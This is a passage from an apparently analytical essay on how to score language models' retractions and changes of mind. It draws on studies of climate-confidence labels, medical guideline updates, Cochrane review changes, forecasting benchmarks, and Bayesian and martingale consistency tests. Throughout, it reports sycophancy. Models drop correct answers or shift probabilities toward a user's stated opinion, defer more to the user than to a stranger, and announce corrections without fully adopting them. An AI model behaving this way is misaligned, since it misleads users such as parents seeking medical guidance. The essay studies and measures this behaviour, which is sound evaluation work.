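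Partial evidence made some models worse. Faced with reported dissent, Gemma-3-12B scored 26.9% with the claim alone, 16.6% with the summary of the evidence, and 11.7% with the research gaps as well. Its score rose to 47.3% when the explanation of the authors' confidence was also included. Apparently, a list of what scientists don't know can make a model more likely to side with a user who says scientists know very little.

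### Is a report of dissent worth anything?

Koneru and colleagues define sycophancy as any shift of probability towards the user's label under pressure. This definition is correct only if the user's message provides no evidence, but in one version the user says that "multiple researchers have told me the evidence base here is actually quite limited".

There are good reasons to give these dissenters little weight. The user names none of them, and someone looking for dissenters could find a few on almost any climate claim. The assessment's label also followed a review of the field.

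But the label partly measures how far scientists agree. The definitions that Koneru and colleagues gave the models pair "high" confidence with medium consensus, and "medium" confidence with competing schools of thought. A report that researchers dissent is therefore directly relevant to which label is right, especially for a model that has seen only the claim.

As an invented example, suppose a user could truthfully report several dissenting researchers for 5% of claims labelled very high confidence, 10% of those labelled high, 20% of those labelled medium and 30% of those labelled low. If the model believes the report and starts from the overall frequencies of the labels, then by Bayes' rule its probabilities should change as follows.

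| Label | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 22% | 10% |
| High | 54% | 47% |
| Medium | 22% | 39% |
| Low | 2% | 4% |

The model has reason to lose some confidence here. But if the right label is "high", its ranked probability score worsens from 0.11 to 0.20, and its small shift towards "low" meets the definition of sycophancy. Assuming that reported dissent is worthless can therefore make a reasonable partial retraction look like a fault.

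But it can't explain the collapse in accuracy, because "high" is still the most probable label after the report. "Low" would overtake it only if users were more than 30 times as likely to report dissent about a low-confidence claim as about a high-confidence one. The models that went from about 50% correct to less than 10% gave the user's report far too much weight.

The assumption is also sound if the model's task is only to report a document's conclusion. The instructions for the neutral runs with evidence were to judge from the supplied text alone, and the opinions of researchers the user has met do not change that text. An evaluator who wants to measure sycophancy about the climate, rather than accuracy in reading a report, should estimate how much evidence a user's message provides before counting every change of answer in response to it as an error.

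### Crediting a model for reporting the conflict

A model can tell the parent that a major review and a major guideline disagree about the antibiotics, instead of expressing the disagreement as a probability. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether a response reports such disagreement.

Their method splits the response into separate claims and compares each claim with every document the model was given. A document may support a claim, contradict it or be irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Liu and colleagues then calculate two numbers, both of which are better when lower:

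- ConflictScore-Count is the share of the response's claims that are in conflict.
- ConflictScore-Ratio takes the contradicting documents as a share of all those that support or contradict a claim, and averages this over the claims.

Suppose that six documents say the antibiotics help and four say they do not. A response that claims only "the drugs help" has a ratio of 0.4, and one that reverses this to "the drugs do not help" has a ratio of 0.6. If the model instead writes that most studies find a benefit but some find none, all ten documents support at least part of the claim. Liu and colleagues count partial support as support, so the ratio falls to 0. A partial retraction that describes the disagreement therefore scores better than keeping or reversing the answer.

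The method has weaknesses as a test of retractions. A model that withdraws its claim and says only "I don't know" may leave no factual claim to score. The count can also miss a plain error, because a claim that all ten documents contradict is not in conflict and so does not raise the count. The ratio does give this error its worst possible value, 1.

The result also depends on how the software splits sentences into claims. Liu and colleagues asked models to write reports from conflicting documents, and GPT-5.4 Mini left 51% of its claims in conflict. Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims to sources reduced this only to 50% and raised Qwen3-32B's figure from 54% to 56%. Liu and colleagues suspect that careful attribution backfired. A sentence saying that one source reports a benefit and another reports none can be split into two claims, each contradicted by some document, even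 though a reader would find the whole sentence balanced.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues told models about the conflicts in their answers and let them answer again. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and has a known correct answer for each question. Among the questions where the method found a conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy on the whole test rose from 84.9% to 89.0%. It rose only to 86.8% when the researchers just asked the model to pay attention to the evidence. So telling a model about conflicts can lead to good retractions, at least when the model can find the right answer by looking again.

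One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After learning that the documents conflicted, it switched to saying that chewing gum is illegal, because most of the documents made that misleading claim. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so a government website counts the same as a careless travel blog.

### Keeping the experts' disagreement

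An evaluator can also leave the disagreement unresolved and publish each expert's verdict, as Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) did in *OpenMTB-Audit*. Two oncologists independently judged whether each of 50 treatments proposed for invented lung cancer cases was supported, partially supported, unsupported, or impossible to judge from the information given. They agreed on 34. For the other 16, the researchers studied the oncologists' written reasons without asking them to settle their disagreements.

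All but one of those disagreements concerned whether a case contained enough information or which acceptable treatment was best. In seven of them, one oncologist insisted on details such as the patient's previous treatment, as the instructions required, while the other thought the genetic evidence was enough. If a model first labeled such a treatment as supported, then retracted that label because the record of previous treatment was missing, only the first oncologist would approve of the retraction. A reader who sees both oncologists' reasons can tell that they disagree about how much information a doctor needs, not about whether the drug works.

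Keeping the reasons also preserves the distinction between each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts, which is lost in an average. The average is 60% both when ten experts each think a claim is 60% likely and when six are certain it is true and four are certain it is false. In the first case every expert would agree with a model that dropped to 60%, but in the second none would. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026), which concerns the interpretation of literature, recommends recording the two separately.

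The drawback is that the evaluator ends up with several verdicts instead of a single score. That is enough to examine one important retraction, but it makes ranking fifty models hard. And with only two oncologists, nobody can tell which one is more typical of the profession.

### Matching opinion or being right

Scores based on a panel share a basic flaw, because they measure how closely a model matches the spread of expert opinion even though the experts may be wrong.

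In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, to diagnose 270 images of skin lesions. Five neural networks had all misclassified 190 of the images and correctly classified the other 80. The dermatologists' diagnoses matched the recorded labels 66.2% of the time on the images the networks got right, but only 29.6% on those they got wrong. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the gap. Among the 254 misclassified images whose labels the researchers could trace to a source, examination of tissue under a microscope had confirmed the label for 245.

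On the difficult images, the dermatologists' majority never identified basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Suppose a model gives one of these cancers a probability of 90%, and nobody on the panel agrees. If the model then lowers that probability to 10%, it abandons a correct diagnosis, yet its score against the panel improves from 0.81 to a nearly perfect 0.01. Its score against the truth worsens from 0.01 to 0.81. The researchers chose these images because they were hard for AI, so the results do not show how often expert panels are wrong in general.

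The same problem can arise when the panel's majority is right, because the share of experts who favor an answer is not the probability that it is correct. In the earlier calculation, a 6 to 4 split among ten independent experts justified 80% confidence in the majority's answer. A model that dropped from 90% to 60% confidence in that answer therefore went too far, and its expected Brier score worsened from 0.17 to 0.20. When scored against the ten experts' answers, however, the same retraction improved the model's Brier score from 0.33 to 0.24.

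Matching the panel is still a reasonable goal in some cases, the simplest being when the user wants to know what experts think. If a parent asks how many specialists recommend the antibiotics, the split is the correct answer, and a model that revises its answer toward that split has corrected itself.

Scoring a retraction against a divided panel can also be reasonable when there is no correct answer beyond the experts' judgments. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) explains that taking a majority vote to recover the correct label assumes there is one underlying truth, whereas a distribution of labels can preserve valid disagreement. Unlike the question of whether a lesion is cancerous, the question of whether a joke is offensive or how to read an ambiguous poem may have no further answer that would prove most of the panel wrong.

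An evaluator can treat the panel's split on a factual question as a probability if similar splits have matched outcomes in the past. For example, when about 60% of experts said yes, the answer should have turned out to be yes about 60% of the time. Checking this requires many once-contested questions that have since been settled, in the same field and with experts chosen in the same way.

Without such a record, an evaluator can still use the split among experts to decide which answers need a closer look. If a model is 90% sure of something that four out of ten specialists deny, it should be able to cite something the four missed, such as a large trial published after they answered.

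## Scoring a retraction when the answer arrives years later

A panel of specialists can give its verdict immediately, but the verdict may be wrong, as the dermatologists' was on basal cell carcinoma. An evaluator who can wait may get a better verdict years later, once a large trial has produced results or reviewers have reached a firmer conclusion. A reliable verdict that arrives only after the answer and the retraction is called delayed ground truth. By the time it arrives, there may be several verdicts from different years, and the evaluator has to decide which to use.

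### Which year's verdict to use

The evaluator could use the verdict that was current when the model answered, the latest verdict, or a list of every verdict with its year.

Suppose the evaluator has chosen Cochrane as the standard, and in 2013 the model withdrew its claim that the antibiotics help and wrote that nobody knows. Cochrane's reviewers had moved in 2011 from asking for better trials to concluding that the drugs appear to help, and they took a similar view in 2019. The model therefore gave up a right answer by both the verdict current in 2013 and the latest one. The dated series gives the same label for both years, and also shows that the reviewers had changed their conclusion only two years before the model answered. Much of the model's training text would still have repeated the old conclusion.

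The labels come out differently with the dataset that Vladika and colleagues built, which dates the last call for better trials to 2011.

| Answer key | With Cochrane's own dates | With the dataset's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict current in 2013 | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
| Latest verdict | Right to wrong | Right to wrong |
| Dated series | Right to wrong in 2013 and in 2019 | Wrong to right in 2013, right to wrong from 2019 |

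One wrong date can reverse the label in the first row. A partial retraction, from 70% to 54%, would have worsened the model's Brier score under both of Cochrane's verdicts, from 2011 and 2019. The dataset's 2011 verdict is "not enough information", which can't be coded as 1 or 0, so the retraction would have no score under it.

Scoring against the verdict current at the time is fairer to the model, which could not have read a 2019 review in 2013. But it rewards agreement with the prevailing view, so a model that found a flaw in a review before the reviewers did would lose marks. Scoring against the latest verdict would reward that model, along with any model that was right by luck. A dated series of verdicts takes more work to compile, but it lets the evaluator find the retractions whose reasons most deserve a closer look, which are those that went against the verdict at the time and matched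 the next one.

### How often verdicts change

How much the choice of year matters depends on how often expert verdicts change. In 2025 Vladika and colleagues estimated this for medicine. They downloaded the abstracts of Cochrane's reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and had a small model, GPT-4o mini, turn each review's objectives into a question and label its conclusions "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions with answers. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the label had changed for 512 of those, or a third. These 512 questions form a second dataset, MedChangeQA.

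The published totals for the old and new labels show which way the verdicts moved.

| Change of verdict | Questions |
|---|---|
| From "not enough information" to supported or refuted | 237 |
| From supported or refuted to "not enough information" | 160 |
| From supported to refuted, or the reverse | 115 |

In 160 cases, then, the reviewers gave up a definite conclusion without adopting the opposite one. A model that had already withdrawn its answer to one of those questions and said that nobody knew would have reached the same position before they did.

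The rate for medical questions in general is probably lower than a third, because reviewers are more likely to return to a question when new trials have appeared. They had never updated 12,122 of the reviews. The labels also contain errors. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked 100 random examples and found 92% of the labels correct. The mistakes were often mix-ups between "refuted", which means reversing an answer, and "not enough information", which means only withdrawing it. The annotators then checked and corrected all 512 changed labels by hand, although the misdated antibiotics review remained. They did not check the 1,023 questions labelled as unchanged in the same way, so the dataset may be missing some real changes.

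The results for AI models are weaker evidence. Eight models, all now old, answered the 512 questions from memory and gave the outdated verdict between 32.0% and 40.6% of the time. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would give the outdated one a third of the time, so these rates do little to support Vladika and colleagues' interpretation that the models relied on outdated knowledge. The models' explanations support it better, because they often cited reviews that were many years old. When the researchers added the first abstract that a medical search engine returned, all five retested models scored higher, so at least some of the errors came from missing information.

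### Announcing a change without adopting it

An evaluator has to establish what the model took back before scoring the retraction against a new verdict. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that models often acknowledge a change in medical advice without fully adopting it. Their October 2026 dataset, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes to individual recommendations, which GPT-5 extracted from successive versions of clinical guidelines.

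The researchers gave each of 14 models an old recommendation and passages from the newer guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each response reflected the general direction of the change, whether it was clinically consistent with the new guideline, and whether it included every clinically important part of the change. The table shows the results for the strongest model and two others.

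| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Adopted the change in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Every model recognised far more changes than it fully adopted, with gaps of 20 to 37 percentage points. Two physicians reviewed 300 responses and found a similar gap. They judged 61 of the 144 incomplete responses clinically incorrect, so many of the omissions mattered clinically. The sample overrepresented some types of change, so these proportions may not hold for the whole dataset.

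Most incomplete responses left something out, such as a condition on who should get a treatment. Although 41.5% of Qwen3-4B's responses did not fully adopt the new guideline, GPT-5 found outdated advice in only 5.9%. Outdated advice appeared in 10.7% of responses when the new guideline changed the strength of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% when it added a new one.

This is probably because a recommendation has many parts, such as the drug, the dose, the patients it applies to and the strength of the advice. A model can state a change in one sentence, but to adopt it, the model has to compare each part with the new text. If it edits the old recommendation instead of writing a new one, any part it fails to check stays in. This fits the finding that models were less likely to adopt a change in full when the new recommendation was long. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence reduced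 the share of responses with outdated advice to 4.3%, but full adoption hardly changed, at 59.3%. Zeng and colleagues note that they studied only what the models wrote, which cannot establish the internal cause.

Models may also accept new advice without rejecting what it contradicts. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, paired 195 current recommendations on diabetes and infectious disease with incompatible versions they wrote to look outdated. GPT-4o endorsed about 90% of the current advice but rejected only about 40% of the "outdated" advice. In belief revision terms, it was adding statements when it should also have been removing the ones they contradicted. Because the researchers made up the outdated versions, a general tendency to agree is a more likely cause of the low rejection rate than memory of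 old guidelines.

An evaluator should therefore compare the advice before and after a retraction part by part, and give no credit for the apology. Suppose a model tells a parent that it was wrong and that the Academy does not support preventive antibiotics for most infants, then suggests a low nightly dose of antibiotics for a one-year-old with mild reflux. The model has stated the guideline correctly but not taken back the advice the parent is about to follow.

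### Asking a model what experts used to think

An evaluator with thousands of old retractions might want a model to grade them by judging what was warranted in, say, 2013. The model would need to know what experts thought at the time. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (May 2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues tested whether models have this knowledge, using TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between versions of a guideline. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

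When the question named the older guideline and its year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current guideline. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on current guidelines and 37.7% on older ones. GPT-4.1 scored 27.4% on the older ones, little better than choosing at random among the four recommendations. Search tools raised GPT-5's score on older guidelines to 51.9% at best.

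In another test, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5's answers did this for 3.6% of the recommendations, GPT-4.1's for 1.8%, and those of three smaller models for none. The test is demanding because each case required 54 answers. Still, in 12.7% of cases GPT-5 endorsed only the newest recommendation for every year, including the years before it existed.

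Newer models may do better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. On questions of knowledge and inference, including some that a model should decline because nobody at the time knew the answer, GPT-4o scored 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra 96.1%. But many of those answers came from reference books and textbooks, whereas a grader of medical retractions needs to know which version of a specialised guideline applied in a given year. Guan and colleagues did not test any model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether the newest models still have the problem.

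A grader that relies on memory could therefore judge the 2013 retraction by today's guideline and report that it used the 2013 standard, which would mislead the evaluator. Giving the grader only the documents available in 2013 should reduce this error, but the grader would still have been trained on data showing how the question later turned out. This is another reason to have graders judge a retraction when it happens and to store their judgments with the documents they used.

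### Recording a forecast before the verdict

The evaluator can also treat the model's answer as a forecast of a future verdict. This takes four steps:

1. Write a question that a later document can settle, and fix the resolution rule, which names the document, the deadline and how to interpret its conclusion.
2. Record the model's probability for each possible verdict, along with the evidence it has.
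3. Record the objection, any new evidence, and the model's probabilities after the retraction.
4. When the verdict arrives, apply a proper scoring rule to both sets of probabilities.

Forecasting benchmarks, which test how well models predict real events, already do most of this. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) included questions such as whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%. The rule for settling that question named the Office for National Statistics as the source, and the office's August 13 release gave the answer. A separate AI agent checked that each agent-written question had an unambiguous answer, and the researchers dropped any question whose outcome they could not establish. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score.

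A rule for the antibiotics would be harder to write. In 2013 the evaluator could have asked what the next Cochrane update would conclude. Suppose the model changed its probabilities after the parent cited the Academy's guideline, as in the first two columns of the table (the numbers are invented). With three possible verdicts, the Brier score is the sum of the three squared errors, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

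| Possible verdict | Probability before | Probability after | Score before, if this is the verdict | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 60% | 45% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Not enough information | 30% | 40% | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Refuted | 10% | 15% | 1.26 | 1.09 |

The 2019 update concluded that the drugs "may reduce" repeat infections. Vladika and colleagues labelled this "supported", which would make the retraction a change for the worse. A stricter reader could label it "not enough information", which would make the retraction an improvement. If the evaluator had not decided in 2013 how to classify "may", the decision would have been made in 2019 by someone who already knew the model's answers.

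This method scores the model's forecast of what Cochrane will conclude, which can differ from its estimate of whether the antibiotics help. A model could give a 70% probability that they help but only a 60% probability that the reviewers will find enough evidence to say so. The evaluator should ask for both probabilities and score only the second. Scoring the first against Cochrane's verdict would reward the model for replacing its estimate of whether the drugs help with a prediction about the reviewers.

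Rewarding only the improvement from the first forecast to the second is also a mistake. Suppose a model believes the answer to a yes-or-no question is 70% likely to be yes. If it first states 50% and then changes to 70%, its expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21, although it has learned nothing. Scoring each forecast separately removes the incentive to misstate the first one, because doing so then worsens the model's score by as much as the correction improves it.

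The form in which benchmarks publish their results can cause a similar problem. ForecastBench, a benchmark that poses new questions every two weeks, now reports a Brier Index, on which Epoch AI explains that a perfect forecaster scores 100% and an uninformed guess 50%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula without the adjustment for difficulty:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

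The square root of an average Brier score is a convenient summary of many forecasts. For a single yes-or-no forecast, however, taking the square root undoes the squaring and leaves the plain difference between the probability and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. An evaluator should therefore average the Brier scores of many retractions before taking the square root.

ForecastBench also adjusts for the difficulty of each question, because models released in different years answer different questions. It subtracts the question's estimated difficulty from each score and adds back the average difficulty. The adjustment cancels out when an evaluator compares a model's forecasts before and after a retraction, since both are about the same question.

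### Scores along the way

Evaluators can get some feedback before the answer arrives. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts on unresolved questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites against the crowd's latest forecast, then switched to the real outcome once it was known. They reasoned that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears. An evaluator could score a medical retraction against a regular survey of specialists in the same way.

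But a model can then do well by repeating the crowd. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reported that GPT-4.5 led all other models on market questions when its instructions included the market's forecast. It gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point of it. On a medical question, this kind of score would favour a model that switched to the specialists' average whenever it learned that average, even if the specialists later turned out to be wrong.

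Repeated forecasts of the same outcome are a better guide to how a model changes its mind. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 events on three or more dates each. They scored each forecast separately and let the models search only news published by that date. With these search tools, the models did better as an event went on: their Brier scores averaged 0.606 in its final third, compared with 0.670 in its first. Without the tools, the average stayed flat. Scores improved most when the models recorded more new evidence, as we would expect if the models were responding to it.

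In that experiment the models started afresh at each date, without seeing their earlier forecasts, so they had nothing to retract. In another version, each model carried forward a "belief notebook" with its previous assessment, the evidence for it and the questions still open. Revising that assessment is much closer to a retraction. The notebook reduced the cost of research but improved the Brier score for only 6 of the 12 models, possibly because some models gave their earlier assessments too much weight. An evaluator could check this by comparing the two versions date by date.

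Researchers can also get results immediately by having models forecast events that have already happened. Wang and colleagues wrote their questions after the events but let the models search only pages that an archive or an AI reviewer had identified as published before July 1, 2026. This works only if the model's training also ended before the cutoff date, because filtering the search results can't remove what the model learned in training. An evaluator therefore can't test the 2013 retraction this way with a current model that was trained on the 2019 review.

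The saved records are useful even when the score is not. Wang and colleagues traced some bad forecasts to correct evidence that the model had applied to the wrong case. A model that used a trial of older children to answer a question about infants would make the same mistake, and the evaluator could find it in the records before the question is settled.

### Questions that never get an answer

Questions that resolve are an unrepresentative sample of contested questions. Cochrane had reviewed nearly nine in ten of its questions only once. Forecasting benchmarks are even more selective. Ye and colleagues kept only events that began and ended within a year, and removed those whose correct outcome already had a market probability close to 100%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) took all 3,000 of its questions from markets that had already resolved.

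*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to contested questions by collecting 500 that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Experts check models' answers over time, and a model gets credit when people verify its solution. But the researchers filtered the 500 from about three million unanswered questions, requiring each to have an objective and verifiable answer. That requirement suits unsolved mathematics problems but would exclude many disputes about how to weigh conflicting trials.

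This selection can badly distort a model's record. Suppose a model makes 100 retractions and 20 of the questions resolve within five years. If 15 of those 20 retractions brought the model closer to the verdict, its success rate appears to be 75%. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, depending on the other 80. Those 80 may well be harder to judge, since questions that one large trial can settle are probably easier than questions on which even large trials disagree.

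The evaluator can reduce the problem by fixing the list of questions in advance and publishing how many remain unresolved. The scoring rule can also count "no new verdict by the deadline" as an outcome, so that every question gets a score on time. But then part of the score depends on how well the model predicts reviewers' schedules, which has little to do with whether it was right to change its mind about a drug.

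### Verdicts that are wrong or change again

A respected body can reach the wrong verdict. ChronoEvo treats the newer guideline as correct, which is reasonable for testing whether a model can follow a document. That assumption would be less reasonable for judging whether the model was right about the antibiotics, because the Academy and Cochrane reached different conclusions from much of the same research. A model could also become good at predicting what a particular committee will write without assessing the evidence any better.

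Where possible, the evaluator should score the retraction against an outcome that is closer to the facts than a guideline, such as a trial result. In 2013, for example, the RIVUR trial was still under way, and the evaluator could have asked whether fewer children would have another infection on antibiotics than on placebo. Within about a year, the trial showed that fewer did. This would have been a quick and fairly objective test of the model's confidence in the drugs, but it would have covered only children with reflux and could not have settled whether the benefit outweighed the drawbacks of treatment.

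Even a well-supported verdict may not last. Doctors once thought that intensive blood sugar control helped critically ill patients, but Wu and colleagues recount that a later study, NICE-SUGAR, found that it increased deaths. If a model had withdrawn the older advice before that study was published, the evaluator would have marked the withdrawal first as a mistake and later as a correction. The evaluator should therefore record the date and source of the verdict behind each score, and add a new score when the verdict changes instead of overwriting the old one.

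### Models that are obsolete by then

Cochrane's four antibiotics reviews came out five, five and eight years apart. Developers replace their models much faster, so a verdict on a model's retraction may arrive long after everyone has stopped using the model. ForecastBench adds a model to its rankings after only 50 days of forecasts, but some of its questions do not resolve until the end of 2050, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025).

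Late verdicts also make it hard to compare old models with new ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) criticises ForecastBench for comparing AI systems with expert human forecasters who answered a different set of questions in 2024. ForecastBench's adjustment for question difficulty helps, but the comparison is still partly an extrapolation. Evaluators of retractions would face the same problem if one model's questions had mostly resolved and another's had not.

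A late score can help an evaluator decide which graders to trust, even though it comes too late to help a parent decide whether to trust today's chatbot. People and written grading instructions can stay in use longer than a model. Suppose two graders judged the same few hundred retractions when they happened, and one was much more likely than the other to approve the retractions that turned out to have moved the models closer to the verdict. The evaluator would have good reason to give that grader's judgments more weight on questions that are still open.

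## Checking a change of mind without an answer key

Some contested questions never get a reliable answer, and a parent can't wait years for one. An evaluator can still check whether a model's change of mind is consistent with its other answers. If a model rates a parent's doubts as worthless evidence and then drops its answer because of them, it has made a mistake whether or not the antibiotics help. Several recent tests use this idea to score models without an answer key, although their designers often used one to check that the scores were meaningful.

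### Comparing the change with the model's own numbers

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model for the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, then check whether its final answer follows from them. Suppose the claim is that long-term antibiotics help, and the evidence is a new trial that found fewer infections among treated children. The evaluator takes five steps:

1. Ask how probable the claim is before the trial (the prior). The model says 0.6.
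2. Ask how probable this trial result would be if the claim were true, and if it were false (the likelihoods). The model says 0.5 and 0.25.
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable the model should find the claim after the trial.
4. Ask the model how probable it finds the claim, given the trial.
5. Repeat step 4 with an opinion added, once from a named stranger ("Emma believes the drugs help") and once from the user ("I believe the drugs help").

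Step 3 gives:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Suppose the model's stated answers are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90.

| Prompt | Stated probability | Odds | Distance from 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 0 |
| Trial and Emma's opinion | 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 0.05 |
| Trial and the user's opinion | 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 0.15 |

Atwell and colleagues use two measures. The first is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds. Emma's opinion multiplies the odds by 4/3, a change of 0.29. Attributing the same opinion to the user multiplies them by another 9/4, a further change of 0.81. This further change is the clearest sign of sycophancy, since the two prompts differ only in who holds the opinion. The second measure is the increase in the distance from the Bayesian answer, here from 0 to 0.15. Over many questions, the researchers combine the distances into a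 root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight.

Both measures depend on an assumption about how much evidence an opinion provides. The Bayesian answer of 0.75 is based only on the trial, so the distance measure counts even the model's small move in response to Emma's opinion as an error, although her opinion might be weak evidence. The comparison with Emma allows for that, but it assumes that the user knows no more than she does. If the user is a kidney specialist, their opinion should move the model further than hers.

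An evaluator could fill this gap by also asking the model how likely the user would be to express this opinion if the drugs helped, and how likely if they did not. The 0.90 is justified only if the opinion is three times as likely when the drugs help as when they do not. If the model's estimates make it only 1.2 times as likely, they support 0.78 and leave the other 12 points unexplained.

Atwell and colleagues tried the method on three tasks: predicting how an unfinished negotiation or argument would end, judging whether an action in a short story was moral, and judging whether behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. For the first two, a GPT-5 model wrote the new evidence. Two annotators checked 100 examples and rated 77% of the evidence about conversations and 92% of the evidence about stories as high quality. For the third task, the evidence was the name of the country.

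All six models in the main results moved significantly further towards an opinion when the user held it than when a stranger did. The total effect of the user's opinion varied widely. It was 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to raise a probability from 75% to 78%, and 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, enough to raise it from 75% to 91%. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.40 for the user and 0.32 for the stranger, so most of its shift was deference to anyone with an opinion.

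A model could do well on the comparison with a stranger without becoming more independent. Training Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers cut the extra shift for the user from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift for the stranger rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total shift for the user fell only to 0.78. An evaluator should report both shifts.

Pressure sometimes brought models closer to the Bayesian answer. Suppose the evidence supports 0.75 and a model answers 0.65 because it underweights the trial. If the user's opinion then pushes it to 0.74, its error falls from 0.10 to 0.01, even though it has no new information about the trial. All six models showed this pattern on questions where they had updated too little and then moved towards the user. Where they had already updated too much, moving towards the user necessarily increased their error, because the opinion always pushed in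 the same direction as the evidence. A smaller error after an objection is therefore weak evidence that the model handled the objection well.

An evaluator can do this arithmetic for a single retraction and use a large gap to identify which step of the model's reasoning to question, but the stated numbers are unreliable. Before anyone offered an opinion, the models' root mean square distance from their own Bayesian answers ranged from 0.20 to 0.45. GPT-4o-mini's figure was 0.20 when the researchers asked for a probability and 0.42 when they asked how many times out of ten the model would call the claim true. A gap of 0.15 in one conversation could therefore easily be noise. An average over hundreds of questions can show that a model tends to favour its user, but not that this tendency caused a particular retraction.

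The prompts in these experiments also contained no earlier answer for the model to take back. To study retractions, an evaluator would have to record the model's probability before the objection and ask for the likelihoods in a separate conversation, so that an answer the model had already given could not influence them.

### Checking whether changes are predictable

Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident today. In the earlier guideline example, the model's confidence in the antibiotics falls from 70% to 54% if a critical guideline appears and rises to 80% if none does. The model assigns a 39% probability to the first outcome and 61% to the second. The weighted average of the two confidence levels is 70%, so although the model's confidence will change either way, the expected change is zero.

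Mathematicians call this the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn it into a test. They collect a model's starting belief b and the change in its belief Δb on many questions, then fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error

The Martingale Score, M, is the estimated slope of that line:

M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ(bᵢ − mean b)²

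If M is zero, the starting belief doesn't help predict the change. A positive M means the model tends to become surer of whatever it already thought, which He et al. call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.1 and the average belief is 50% both before and after, a belief of 80% typically rises to 83% and a belief of 20% falls to 17%.

A negative value means that strong beliefs tend to weaken. With M at −0.1, the same two beliefs would move to 77% and 23%. A model that moved to 50% whenever anyone objected would score −1, and one that always reversed its answer, for example from 80% to 20%, would score −2.

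The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. Some asked for forecasts of real events, some came from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, and some asked whether an AI conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o read the reasoning and gave a probability at each stage. The researchers asked it for its own assessment as an independent observer, so the scores partly reflect how persuasive it found the reasoning.

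With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the forum's questions, which most resemble contested questions. These scores are per step of reasoning, so the effect may build up over a long answer. Telling the models to be critical of their first opinion hardly helped. In debates about forecasts, no score differed significantly from zero.

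He and colleagues then compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, measured by the Brier score. Across forecasting set-ups, Martingale Scores further from zero went with worse forecasts. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which is what always guessing 50% would earn, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score slightly worse than 0.25. This is encouraging for a test that uses no answers, but it doesn't establish that entrenchment caused the errors, since a weak model might be both entrenched and inaccurate. They did not show the same link for papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy. That is a concern for contested questions, where expert verdicts are noisy too.

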